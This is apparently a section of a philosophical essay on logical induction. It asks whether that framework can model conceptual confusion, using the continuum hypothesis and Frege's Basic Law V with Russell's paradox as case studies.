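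Good behaviour in the limit is easy to arrange. A reasoner could give every sentence a credence of 0 and change it to 1 when a proof turns up. The more impressive results are about credences before the proof. One of them, called provability induction, concerns a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write down quickly, even if their proofs are extremely long. If Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth theorem on day n, then

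Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

For instance, suppose that a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input and takes longer to run on larger inputs, and that the axioms don't prove that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. Let φₙ be the sentence that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. The only way to prove φₙ may be to run the program, which could take until long after day n. Yet for all large enough n, the price of φₙ is close to $1 by day n. If the price of φₙ on day n kept falling below 95 cents as n grew, a trader could buy a share each time and eventually make at least 5 cents on each.

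Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting new ones before checking them. A logical inductor also learns relations between sentences. For each input, the prices of "the program outputs 0", "the program outputs 1" and "the program outputs 2" come to total about 1, even while the output is still unknown. But the general claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input has a limiting price below 1, however many inputs have been verified, because the axioms do not prove it.

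Another result covers sequences with no pattern that an efficient method can find. Take the sentences "the A(n)th digit of pi is a 7", where A(n) is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even A(4) is far too large to write out. The sentences are quick to write down but very slow to check. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of its sentences are true in the long run. The same must hold for every infinite selection that an efficient method could make from the sequence, even a method that uses the market prices. They prove that Pₙ(φₙ) then approaches p. So if no such method can predict these digits of pi, the price for a 7 approaches 0.1. If the price kept falling to 7 cents, a trader could buy at that price, collect a dollar on about one share in ten, and gain 3 cents per share on average. To limit its risk, the trader would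 wait for earlier bets to settle before making new ones.

This is plain logical uncertainty, and a logical inductor handles it well. It can assign a price of about 0.1, which may stay there for a very long time. When the deductive process settles the digit, the price goes to 0 or 1. The reasoner reaches the answer by its own thinking, and the words in the question keep the same meaning throughout.

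Reasonable credences can have a terrible track record for a while. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a particular distant digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. Someone who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence a credence of 0.5. But after a late cluster turns out true, nearly all of the sentences so far have been true, and this person gave them a credence of only 0.5. A long run of bad predictions is therefore weak evidence of confusion, since the concepts in this example are clear.

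### What the framework assumes about meaning

Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the sentences of the language make claims about mathematical objects such as numbers or programs. They sometimes use an English phrase such as "Goldbach's conjecture" to name a sentence, assuming that someone could expand it into a precise claim about arithmetic. This is harmless for Goldbach's conjecture because "even", "prime" and "sum" have exact definitions. In 1700, nobody could have expanded "infinity minus infinity is zero" into a precise claim. People have to work out what the words should mean before a logical inductor starts assigning probabilities.

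The definition of a world also assumes that every sentence is either true or false. No world leaves a sentence without a truth value or makes it true in one sense and false in another. In the limit, a price of 0.5 means that half the probability lies on worlds where the sentence is true and half on worlds where it is false. Probabilities over these worlds can't represent doubt about whether a sentence has a definite meaning, unless the language contains further sentences about meaning.

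The language is also fixed from the start, but it already contains every concept that its symbols can define. For example, the language of set theory has formulas for "these two collections have the same size" and "these two orderings have the same length". A logical inductor for set theory would have prices for sentences about both, even if no human had ever distinguished them. Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss this kind of case, but it weakens the complaint that a fixed language leaves no room for new concepts. However, these formulas are among infinitely many others, and the framework has no way to identify which one a puzzled person meant, or should have meant, by "infinity".

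The algorithm calculates prices without using the meanings of sentences, although interpreting the prices relies heavily on meaning. The deductive process gives it only a series of lists like "#92305 or #19666 is true; #8517 is false". Given such lists for Peano arithmetic, it develops accurate prices for claims about arithmetic. A trader can also profit without information about what a sentence means. If φ costs less than "not not φ", the trader can buy the first and sell the second, and the two shares will have the same value whatever φ is about. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as one of the main reasons the framework works, since a trader can contribute by removing one type of inconsistency from the prices without predicting anything about the world.

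Van Fraassen's objection to Garber, that the symbol for entailment could mean almost anything, has less force here. If a theory T and the evidence E are both formulas of the language, then "there is a proof of E from T" is a long but exact claim about arithmetic. The deductive process supplies many theorems about it, including the rule for chains of entailments that Garber's model lacked. A number like #19666 therefore has definite logical relations to many other sentences, which Garber's symbol did not have. But the prices will not settle what a symbol means if the axioms leave it open.

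The framework also applies outside mathematics. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, it needs only a set of basic sentences that can be true or false, a way to combine them, and a process that asserts some of the combinations over time. The basic sentences could be about the individual bits of a webcam image, and the prices would then come to predict the webcam feed. Some could be about the webcam and others about arithmetic, so that one market would cover both observation and logic.

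In principle, the basic sentences could also be ordinary English ones, including confused ones. Garrabrant and colleagues do not propose this, but their proof of convergence would still hold as long as the accepted list stayed consistent, because the proof does not depend on what the sentences mean. The price of "Infinity minus infinity is zero" would settle at a value that depends on the traders' rules and on how the accepted list connects the sentence to others. If the list never decided the sentence, its price could look just like that of a clear sentence that the axioms leave open. So a logical inductor can give a confused sentence a credence that shows no sign of the confusion.

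### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never stops a market from being a logical inductor. One could set every price to zero on day 23, and all the theorems would still hold. We therefore can't use the criterion to judge whether the prices on any particular day are sensible. An odd price might reflect some deep difficulty with a concept, or the market might just not have run long enough to correct it.

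We also cannot know in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any threshold below 1, a deadline after which the price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were provable. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so the price will eventually be below some threshold after that threshold's deadline, which would show that the sentence is not provable. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can calculate these deadlines.

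Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, take a philosophical approach to the same difficulty. They want probabilities that cover the whole language of arithmetic and that we can compute. They prove that no computable assignment can give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability of 1 and also add up correctly for sentences that exclude each other. At best, a computer can approach such an assignment in the limit, with no guarantee at any finite stage of how close its current figure is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They think this is useless in practice, since for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". They note that statisticians also rely on results about the long run, but usually know how quickly their estimates improve.

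Mercier and colleagues do not mention logical induction, but the limiting prices of a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic are an assignment of the kind they describe. Limit coherence gives those prices the required properties, and a computer can calculate each day's prices on the way to the limit. A defender could reply that the daily prices matter more than the limit. They do not have to respect every theorem, and provability induction ensures that many of them are good long before a proof is found, which is an advantage over a method that is only good in the limit. But provability induction also holds only from some unknown day onwards, so the objection still stands for anyone who wants to know whether to trust today's price.

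A logical inductor does not select which sentences to concentrate on. Someone who cares about Goldbach's conjecture cannot direct it to related sentences either, and Garrabrant and colleagues count this among the main open problems. A logical inductor does make better use of old evidence over time, because it finds new patterns in data it already has. But Garrabrant and colleagues think a full solution to the problem of old evidence would explain how to come up with theories like Einstein's, which accounted for a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Their algorithm finds such theories only by brute force, running through every efficient method of finding patterns. Clearing up confusion raises the same problem, because brute force might find a rule that tracks the right concept but would not explain how Cantor or Maxwell knew where to look.

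### Later work

*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, still presents logical induction as one way to assign something like probabilities to unproved statements. Other researchers have kept the aim but changed the method. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts two ways to estimate a mathematical quantity. A logical inductor reasons inductively, giving more weight to methods that have done well so far. A heuristic estimator instead starts from arguments about the quantity. Following earlier work by Paul Christiano and others, it presumes that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument that they are connected. A person could examine these arguments for a bad concept, whereas the price in a logical inductor comes from a mixture of betting rules, which is much harder to examine.

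Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach from estimating to choosing. In each of a series of decisions, their agent picks one of several options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and promise a reward. To be rational, the agent must meet two conditions. Its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total promised.

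They illustrate this with bets on pi. In round t, the agent can take a known reward x, which varies from round to round, or bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 if it is 0. One hypothesis always recommends the known reward and promises exactly x. It never breaks a promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another always recommends the bet on pi and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, this hypothesis does better than it promises, so the agent's estimate must also approach at least 0.5. Since the estimates cannot be too high on average, the agent must actually earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average. To do so, it must bet on pi when x is below 0.5 and take the known reward when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

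This is the right behaviour for someone who can't calculate the digits, whereas ordinary decision theory recommends calculating them. But like a logical inductor, the agent only learns to behave well in the long run. Oesterheld et al. say that no theory could give us the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture with our colleagues.

Their agent also learns from rewards instead of from a list of true sentences, so its options do not have to be true or false. This removes one obstacle to modelling confusion, since an agent could learn which ways of using a half-understood concept earn rewards without deciding what the concept means. But the rewards raise the same difficulty, because whoever decides when a bet on a confused sentence pays has already chosen what the sentence should mean.

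## The continuum hypothesis: a concept its axioms do not settle

Set theorists can state the continuum hypothesis exactly, but they disagree about whether it has an answer. It is the most favourable case for logical induction because the suspected confusion is about a symbol of a formal language.

### A question the axioms leave open

Two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. The whole numbers and the even numbers have the same size, for instance, because each number n pairs with 2n. In 1874 Cantor proved that the whole numbers cannot be paired off this way with the real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line, so there is more than one infinite size. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set of real numbers has a size strictly between these two. In symbols it is 2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₁, where ℵ₀ is the size of the whole numbers, ℵ₁ is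 the next infinite size, and 2^ℵ₀ is the size of the real numbers. Cantor could not prove it, and David Hilbert put it first on his list of problems for the twentieth century.

Mathematicians usually reason about sets from a list of axioms known as ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). These include the axiom that sets with the same members are identical and the axiom that every set has a power set, the set of all its subsets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, two results explain why Cantor and Hilbert failed to settle the hypothesis. In 1938 Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute it, provided ZFC is consistent. He described a restricted universe containing only sets definable step by step from earlier ones, and proved that the axioms and the hypothesis both hold there. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove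 the hypothesis either. His method, called forcing, adds new sets to a universe while keeping the axioms true, and he added enough new real numbers to make the hypothesis fail.

Logicians call such a sentence independent of the axioms. Some questions outside set theory are independent too. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) gives the example of a conjecture by Irving Kaplansky about Banach algebras, which belong to analysis. William Easton showed that ZFC leaves the size of the set of real numbers almost entirely open. It could be ℵ₁, ℵ₂ or ℵ₁₇, among many others.

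Gödel thought that mathematicians needed better axioms, and proposed ones that assert the existence of extremely large infinite sets. These large cardinal axioms later settled many other independent questions, but Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that the standard ones cannot settle the continuum hypothesis.

### Is "set" definite enough?

Cohen concluded that the question has no answer. In his view, one can add either the hypothesis or its negation to the axioms, and neither choice is correct. Gödel concluded that the hypothesis is either true or false and that the axioms are too weak to determine which.

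W. Hugh Woodin has done the most to make Gödel's position work. He looked for axioms that would stop forcing from changing the answers to questions about the part of the universe of sets just large enough to express the continuum hypothesis. Assuming large cardinals and an unproved conjecture, he showed that such axioms exist and that the hypothesis is false under all of them. One of these axioms stands out because it makes that part of the universe as rich as possible, in a precise sense, and it implies that there are ℵ₂ real numbers. Woodin's later work suggests a different axiom, which would describe the whole universe and make the hypothesis true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival axiom with similar virtues that would make it false. Shivaram Lingamneni argues that no programme in set theory promises to decide the question in a genuinely realist way.

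In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Solomon Feferman (1997) describes his belief that the problem is inherently vague as a "gut feeling" based on history and philosophy. The history includes Levy and Solovay's result, which rules out a whole class of proposed solutions. The philosophical worry is that the hypothesis concerns every set of real numbers, including sets that no rule picks out, and Feferman regards this concept of an arbitrary set as vague in a way that nobody can fix without replacing it with a different concept.

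Feferman also proposed a formal test for definiteness, using a system that treats the real line as definite but does not assume that every sentence about arbitrary sets is either true or false. A question is definite if the system can prove that its answer is either yes or no. Michael Rathjen (2014), in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories*, proved that the continuum hypothesis fails the test, as Feferman had conjectured. This will not persuade someone who agrees with Gödel, because the system lacks an assumption that Gödel would make about arbitrary sets. Harvey Friedman (2014), in *Thoughts on CH 1*, accepts the general thrust of Feferman's view but has no feel for what a "definite mathematical problem" would be apart from what mathematicians actually do.

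In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), Joel David Hamkins proposes that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that all these universes are real. He compares forcing to the discovery of complex numbers. No real number is a square root of −1, but mathematicians who calculated with such roots anyway were glimpsing a larger number system. *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012) describes the hypothesis as a switch that set theorists can turn on or off, because they now move so easily between universes. Hamkins considers the question settled because set theorists know in detail how the hypothesis behaves across these universes.

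Hamkins predicts that no new axiom will settle the continuum hypothesis in the old sense, because set theorists have too much experience of universes in which any such axiom fails. His main example is Chris Freiling's 1986 attempt. Suppose a function f assigns a countable set of points to every point on a line, where a countable set is one no larger than the set of whole numbers. If two darts thrown at the line land at x and y, then y should almost certainly miss f(x), because f(x) is so small, and by symmetry x should miss f(y). Freiling's axiom says that for every such function, some pair of points miss each other's sets. This is equivalent to the negation of the continuum hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, one can arrange the points in an order in which each has only countably many predecessors. Let f(x) contain x and its predecessors. Then, for any two points, the earlier one belongs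 to the later one's set. Mathematicians knew enough about sets with no well-defined length or area to distrust the intuition about darts, and most did not accept the axiom.

Woodin objects to a version of pluralism that accepts large cardinals and counts a sentence as true only if it holds in every universe that forcing can reach. If another of his conjectures is right, then on this view a large class of truths about the whole universe of sets could be computed from truths about one limited part of it, which conflicts with the idea that the universe is too rich to describe from below. Hamkins argues that anyone who defends a single universe must also explain how set theorists' experience of the others could be an illusion.

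### A symbol that starts with no meaning

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example that fits this dispute well, although they introduce it for a technical reason. The inductor starts with only the rules of logic and a language that contains the symbol "∈". Set theorists read "x ∈ y" as "x is a member of y", but at the start no axiom mentions the symbol, so it could stand for any relation. Each axiom of ZFC then partly defines "∈" by ruling out some of the relations it could stand for.

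ZFC has infinitely many axioms, which creates a difficulty. If the inductor gave each one a credence of 0.5 and treated them as independent coin tosses, its credence in the first ten together would be 1/1,024, and its credence in all of them would be zero. Their uniform non-dogmatism theorem rules this out. For any list of sentences that a program can generate and that is consistent with the axioms, the theorem gives a single number ε above zero such that

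P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every n,

where P∞ is the limiting price. If φₙ is the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC, the inductor gives positive probability to "∈" obeying them all, assuming that ZFC is consistent.

The proof uses a series of traders, in which trader k buys up to k + 1 shares in these conjunctions, only at prices below 1/(k + 1) dollars, so it can never lose more than $1. If the limiting prices had no positive lower bound, every trader would eventually buy all its shares. In a world where "∈" obeys all the axioms, trader k's shares would then be worth k + 1 dollars, and some efficient mixture of these traders would exploit the market.

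Another theorem, closure under conditioning, describes what happens when someone adopts an axiom. The conditional price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 1. The cap is needed because an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works for these sentences might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which gives a ratio of 12. Despite such errors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the old axioms plus B. The same holds if one conditions on one more axiom each day, so an inductor that began with a meaningless "∈" can become an inductor for ZFC.

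The uncertainty that remains after conditioning looks a lot like credence spread over different ways of completing the concept of a set. "The real numbers have size ℵ₁", "they have size ℵ₂" and "they have size ℵ₁₇" are each consistent with ZFC, so each has a limiting price above zero. Because they exclude each other, their prices total at most 1. The prices might be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.001. Garrabrant and colleagues do not interpret the prices this way, but Hamkins's view makes this interpretation natural. He identifies a concept of set with the universe it gives rise to, and every world consistent with ZFC describes at least one such universe. On his view, the limiting prices are weights over concepts of set, with concepts grouped together when the same sentences are true in their universes.

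This partly answers the objection that a confused person cannot divide their credence among precise readings that nobody has thought of yet. Nobody has to list the completions of "set" for the inductor, because it gives weight to every consistent extension of the axioms that a program can generate. It therefore passes the first test, at least if being confused means not having decided how to complete the concept.

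But people's concept of a set may not match the axioms. Hamkins reports that many good mathematicians find it obvious that a larger set must have more subsets. Set theorists know that this principle is independent of ZFC and almost never accept it as an axiom. Hamkins imagines a history in which mathematicians adopted it early, because an important theorem needed it, and came to regard universes of sets without it as strange. An inductor using that history's axioms would become certain of the principle, while one using ours would not, even though mathematicians in both histories might have started with the same rough idea of a collection.

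### What fixes the price?

The non-dogmatism theorem guarantees that the limiting price of an independent sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of the continuum hypothesis fell towards 0, a trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on a share when the price dropped below 1/2, another 25 cents when it dropped below 1/4, and so on. The trader could never lose more than its dollar. But because ZFC never refutes the hypothesis, each of these shares is worth a dollar in some plausible world where the hypothesis is true, so the trader's possible winnings would have no limit. By the same argument applied to the negation, the price cannot approach 1.

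The Occam bounds add a little more. They use the complexity κ(φ) of a sentence, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For some constant C above zero, every independent sentence satisfies

C × 2^(−κ(φ)) ≤ P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

Complicated sentences can therefore have probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than simple sentences can. If the shortest program that prints the continuum hypothesis were 1,000 bits long, the lower bound on the hypothesis's probability would be C divided by 2^1000, which rules out almost no probabilities. The bounds don't favour the hypothesis or its negation, because a program that prints the hypothesis needs only a small change to print the negation.

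The axioms barely constrain the price of the continuum hypothesis. This follows from closure under conditioning, although Garrabrant and colleagues do not draw the conclusion. Suppose we add to the language a new sentence B that no axiom mentions, and the limiting prices are 0.5 for the continuum hypothesis, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for both together. The price of "the continuum hypothesis or B" is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Conditioning on this sentence raises the price of the hypothesis to 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67, but adds no theorem about sets, because B could be true whatever sets are like. If we ignore every sentence containing B, the remaining prices form a logical inductor for ZFC alone.

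So one inductor for ZFC assigns the hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and another assigns it 0.67, and both have all the guaranteed properties. Replacing B with a sufficiently improbable combination of such sentences can bring the probability as close to 1 as we like. Conditioning on "the hypothesis is false or B" moves it towards 0 instead.

The deductive process for ZFC never supplies a proof or refutation of the continuum hypothesis that would bring these two inductors together. Their difference is therefore unlike the usual dependence of Bayesian credences on a starting point, which is no objection to probability. Two people may disagree about a coin's bias before they toss it, but tossing it brings them together. The difference between 0.5 and 0.67 comes from details such as the order in which an algorithm lists its traders, and Woodin and Hamkins do not disagree about details of that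 sort.

### A hidden fact or an unsettled concept?

Two comparisons show why the limiting price alone cannot tell an unsettled concept from plain uncertainty, as the second test requires.

The axioms for a group describe any system with an operation that behaves in certain ways like addition. They do not settle whether xy always equals yx. It does when the operation is adding integers, but not when it is combining rotations of a cube. Nobody thinks there is a hidden fact about which answer is right for "the" group operation. Yet an inductor that has only the group axioms gives "xy always equals yx" a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.

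Gödel proved that ZFC cannot prove the sentence "ZFC is consistent" unless ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC does not prove its own inconsistency either, the sentence is independent, and an inductor for ZFC also gives it a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. But there does seem to be a fact about whether ZFC is consistent, because a computer that lists every proof from ZFC either eventually prints a contradiction or never does.

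A price of 0.4 for the continuum hypothesis fits both Gödel's view of it and Hamkins's. Gödel thought that the hypothesis has a definite answer, like the second case. Hamkins thinks that it is closer to the first, and quotes László Kalmár's guess in 1965 that mathematicians would one day say "let us take a set theory" as they now take a group.

A defender could look at the prices of related sentences instead. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor learns to expect that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction up to any length that a program can specify, though it never becomes certain that ZFC is consistent. The continuum hypothesis has no comparable series of checkable cases. But this difference comes from the logical form of the two sentences, since only the consistency of ZFC is a claim that a search will never succeed. Gödel thought the continuum hypothesis has an answer, though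 he did not think it has this form.

The framework also favours the view that the hypothesis is either true or false, because the limiting probabilities of the hypothesis and its negation must add up to 1. A pluralist who counts a sentence as true only if it holds in every universe would give credence 0 to the hypothesis being true and credence 0 to its being false. Feferman would not grant that either the hypothesis or its negation must be true. An inductor can still represent Feferman's view indirectly, through sentences about his formal system. Rathjen's theorem is ordinary mathematics, so an inductor for ZFC would become certain of it. But the inductor would also be certain that the hypothesis is either true or false, and it has no way to use the first belief to reassess the second.

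### Pricing independence itself

In Hilbert's time, a mathematician with a credence of 0.5 in the continuum hypothesis might have been waiting for a proof. An inductor's price of 0.5 is ambiguous in the same way on any given day, because no program can calculate how long a theorem's price will take to approach 1. A price of 0.5 on day one million could belong to an independent sentence or to a theorem whose proof takes a billion days to find.

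The inductor can also price a separate sentence, "the continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC". This is a claim about which proofs exist, so it is a sentence of arithmetic. It implies that ZFC is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, and ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. But Gödel's and Cohen's arguments work within ZFC, so ZFC can prove that if it is consistent, the hypothesis is independent of it. ZFC therefore proves that independence and consistency are equivalent, and an inductor for ZFC gives both claims the same limiting price. If the inductor also takes the consistency of ZFC as an axiom, the price of the independence claim goes to 1.

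For a distant digit of pi, by contrast, the price of "this is independent of ZFC" goes to 0, because ZFC can prove what the digit is. So an inductor can eventually distinguish questions that more calculation will answer from questions that its axioms will never answer. This is a success on the second test, and it addresses the worry that a confused reasoner might keep calculating forever. But it is a limited success, because "ZFC is consistent" is also independent, and few people would blame that on an unclear concept. The algorithm also doesn't connect the two prices to a decision to stop calculating.

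Whether the inductor passes the third test, by clearing up the confusion through its own reasoning, depends on who is right about sets. On Cohen's view, there is nothing more to know about the hypothesis's truth once we know that it is independent. Hamkins would add detailed knowledge of how it behaves across universes, which consists largely of theorems that the inductor can learn. On either view, the inductor would clear up the confusion, except that it would still assign a probability to the hypothesis. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) describes a formal theory of the multiverse in which every set is countable from the standpoint of the universe behind all the others, and the continuum hypothesis cannot even be expressed.

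If Gödel and Woodin are right, someone has to find and justify a new axiom. The inductor can help work out the consequences. For example, conditional on Woodin's axiom that implies there are ℵ₂ real numbers, its probability that there are ℵ₂ goes to 1. It also gives the axiom a positive probability, provided the axiom is consistent with ZFC. But Woodin recommends the axiom because it makes part of the universe as rich as possible, and no share in the inductor's market pays out for richness. The axiom's probability stays below 1 until someone adds it to the list of accepted axioms.

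If Feferman is right, adding an axiom would not answer the original question. *Feferman on inherent vagueness of CH*, a reply on the same mailing list, points out that if the hypothesis is too vague to be true or false, making it precise enough to have an answer gives it a new meaning. Mathematicians who did this would be wrong to say they had settled "the" continuum hypothesis. In an inductor, the sentence's symbols would stay the same and its price would rise from 0.4 to 1, just as if someone had found a proof.

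## Frege's sets: a concept whose rules contradict each other

The axioms of ZFC leave some questions about sets open, whereas Gottlob Frege's earlier rules implied both yes and no to one question. Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic alone, and published his attempt in *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (The Basic Laws of Arithmetic), in two volumes, in 1893 and 1903. In June 1902, while the second volume was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege that the system seemed to lead to a contradiction.

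### Russell's contradiction

Frege assumed that every condition has an extension, which is the collection of all the things that satisfy it. The extension of "x is a teacup" is the collection of all teacups. Even "x is a teacup and not a teacup" has an extension, the empty collection. If εF is the extension of a condition F, then Frege's Basic Law V is

εF = εG if and only if F and G are true of exactly the same things.

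For example, "x is an even prime number" and "x is the positive square root of 4" are both true only of the number 2, so they have the same extension.

Law V lets every condition define a collection. Frege counted x as a member of a collection if the collection is the extension of some condition that x satisfies. So if x satisfies F, x is a member of εF. And if x is a member of εF, then x satisfies some condition G with the same extension as F. By Law V, F and G are true of the same things, so x satisfies F too. The members of εF are therefore exactly the things that satisfy F, whatever F is. Logicians now call this principle naive comprehension.

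Russell's condition, R, is "x is the extension of some condition that x does not satisfy". In other words, x is a collection that is not a member of itself. The collection of all teacups satisfies R, because it is not a teacup. Let r be the extension of R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell’s Paradox* derives the contradiction in Frege's system roughly as follows:

1. Suppose r satisfies R. Then r is the extension of some condition F that r does not satisfy.
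2. R and F both have the extension r, so by Law V they are true of the same things. Since r does not satisfy F, it does not satisfy R.
3. The supposition has refuted itself, so r does not satisfy R.
4. But r is the extension of R. So r is the extension of a condition that it does not satisfy, which is just what R requires. So r satisfies R.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. Frege replied that Law V must be false and hastily added an appendix about the problem to the second volume.

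### Putting the law on the accepted list

The most direct way to model Frege is to give a logical inductor a deductive process that lists Law V, the rest of Frege's logic and their consequences. Nobody noticed the contradiction for nine years. The algorithm can represent this period because Law V remains true in some plausible worlds until the process lists the contradiction.

Suppose this happens on day 300. If C is the sentence "r satisfies R", the list now contains "C if and only if not C". No world can make this true, and the list only grows, so no world is plausible from day 300 on.

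This means that every computable sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion for Frege's system. The price of "1+1=2" could stay at zero forever, or jump between zero and a dollar every day. A trader can exploit the market only if its possible winnings in plausible worlds have no upper limit. From day 300 onwards there are no plausible worlds in which to value the trader's shares, so no new values are added. Before day 300 the trader has dealt in only finitely many sentences, which can be true or false in only finitely many combinations, so the set of values is finite and has an upper limit. Therefore no trader can exploit the market, whatever the prices are.

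This conclusion follows directly from Garrabrant and colleagues' definition of exploitation, though they do not draw it. It doesn't conflict with their convergence and coherence results, because they prove those results assuming that the axioms are consistent.

When the rules contradict each other, the criterion permits any prices at all. It doesn't require every sentence to be priced at a dollar, even though everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. The algorithm for finding prices also breaks down, because it limits each trader's bets by looking for the worst case among the plausible worlds, and there are none left. Someone could add a rule that trading then stops, in which case the algorithm would price every sentence at zero, or they could let the traders bet without budgets. Both versions would satisfy the criterion.

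Frege, by contrast, gave up Law V and remained sure that 1+1=2. A deductive process can't drop a law, because each day's list must include everything on the previous day's. Someone would have to start a new inductor with a different list, and by then they would already have done the reasoning that the model was supposed to do.

### Studying the theory from outside

The inductor could instead work from the axioms of arithmetic and treat Frege's system as something to study. "Frege's system is inconsistent" then means that a proof of a contradiction exists in that system. Checking Russell's derivation proves this claim in arithmetic, so the claim's price goes to 1.

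Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result about sequences of theories. Suppose a program quickly lists theories Γ₁, Γ₂, Γ₃ and so on, and all of them are inconsistent. Then

Pₙ("Γₙ is inconsistent") → 1 as n grows.

For example, suppose a slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, and let Γₙ be Peano arithmetic plus the false claim that the program outputs 3 on input n. Finding the contradiction in Γₙ may require running the program, which could take until long after day n. Yet for all large enough n, the inductor assigns high probability to "Γₙ is inconsistent" by day n. Provability induction guarantees this because each of these statements is a theorem that is easy to write down. A naive reasoner who trusts every theory until they find a contradiction would also reject each Γₙ eventually, but much later.

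This result would have been little help to Frege, who needed a warning about one theory. If Frege's system is the fifth theory in the sequence, nothing follows about the probability that the inductor assigns to its consistency on day 5, because the result only covers large enough n. If the sequence repeats Frege's system every day, the result implies only that this probability will eventually be low. The result also requires every theory in the sequence to be inconsistent, so in 1900 nobody could have known that it applied to a list including Frege's system without already knowing that the system was inconsistent.

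At least one sequence of theories bears on what went wrong, in which Γₙ is Frege's system plus the nth sentence in some list of possible extra axioms. Every Γₙ is inconsistent, so the inductor learns that adding axioms will not make the system consistent. It also learns to trust any consistent theory in the same limited way it learns to trust ZFC. Together, these results would lead the inductor to distrust every listed system that keeps all of Frege's assumptions and trust consistent systems that drop Law V, which is close to Frege's own diagnosis.

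However, this inductor only has beliefs about what people can prove from Law V, not a belief in Law V itself. Those beliefs are clear, so it models someone like Russell, who studied the confusion in Frege's book, rather than someone like Frege, who was confused himself.

### Supposing the law for the sake of argument

A person can also reason about Law V by asking what would follow if it were true. In an inductor, this means conditioning on the law. Closure under conditioning implies that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the inductor's axioms plus Law V. This still holds if the axioms refute the law, but it then guarantees nothing about the prices, because any sequence of prices is a logical inductor for contradictory axioms.

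Conditional prices can also become meaningless. Suppose Law V has a price of 0.4 and "Law V and A" has a price of 0.36, so the price of A conditional on Law V is 0.9. As the refutation of Law V approaches, the two prices might fall to 0.001 and 0.0002. The conditional price of A would then be 0.2, though nobody has learned anything about whether A would follow from Law V. If the price of Law V reaches zero, the paper's definition sets every price conditional on Law V to 1, including those of "1+1=2" and its negation.

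Garrabrant and colleagues discuss this problem using Fermat's last theorem. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, the mathematician would have said that there would be "non-modular" elliptic curves, which many mathematicians believed did not exist. The theorem was proved in 1994, so in classical logic its negation implies everything, and "1=2" is an equally correct answer. The first answer still seems more reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues expect an inductor to give such sensible answers while it is still far from refuting the assumption, but in 2016 they had no guarantee of this and listed the problem as open.

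Good answers to such questions would help someone repair a broken theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic*, the contradiction long overshadowed a deep result in Frege's book, that arithmetic can be derived from a principle weaker than Law V. Under this principle, the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can be paired off with none left over. Frege derived the principle from Law V, but one can adopt it as an axiom instead and abandon Law V.

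Classical logic derives both arithmetic and "2+2=5" from Law V, but in a useful sense only arithmetic followed from it. A reasoner who could see this difference would know which part of the system to rescue. An inductor's conditional prices might reflect the difference for a while, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

### Living with the contradiction

Another response is to change the logic. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply every statement, so someone can accept that r both is and is not a member of itself without having to accept that 2+2=5.

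It is fairly easy to define credences for such a logic. Let a world make each sentence true, false or both, and let P(A) be the total weight of the worlds in which A is true, including those in which it is also false. Then

P(A) + P(not A) = 1 + P(A and not A).

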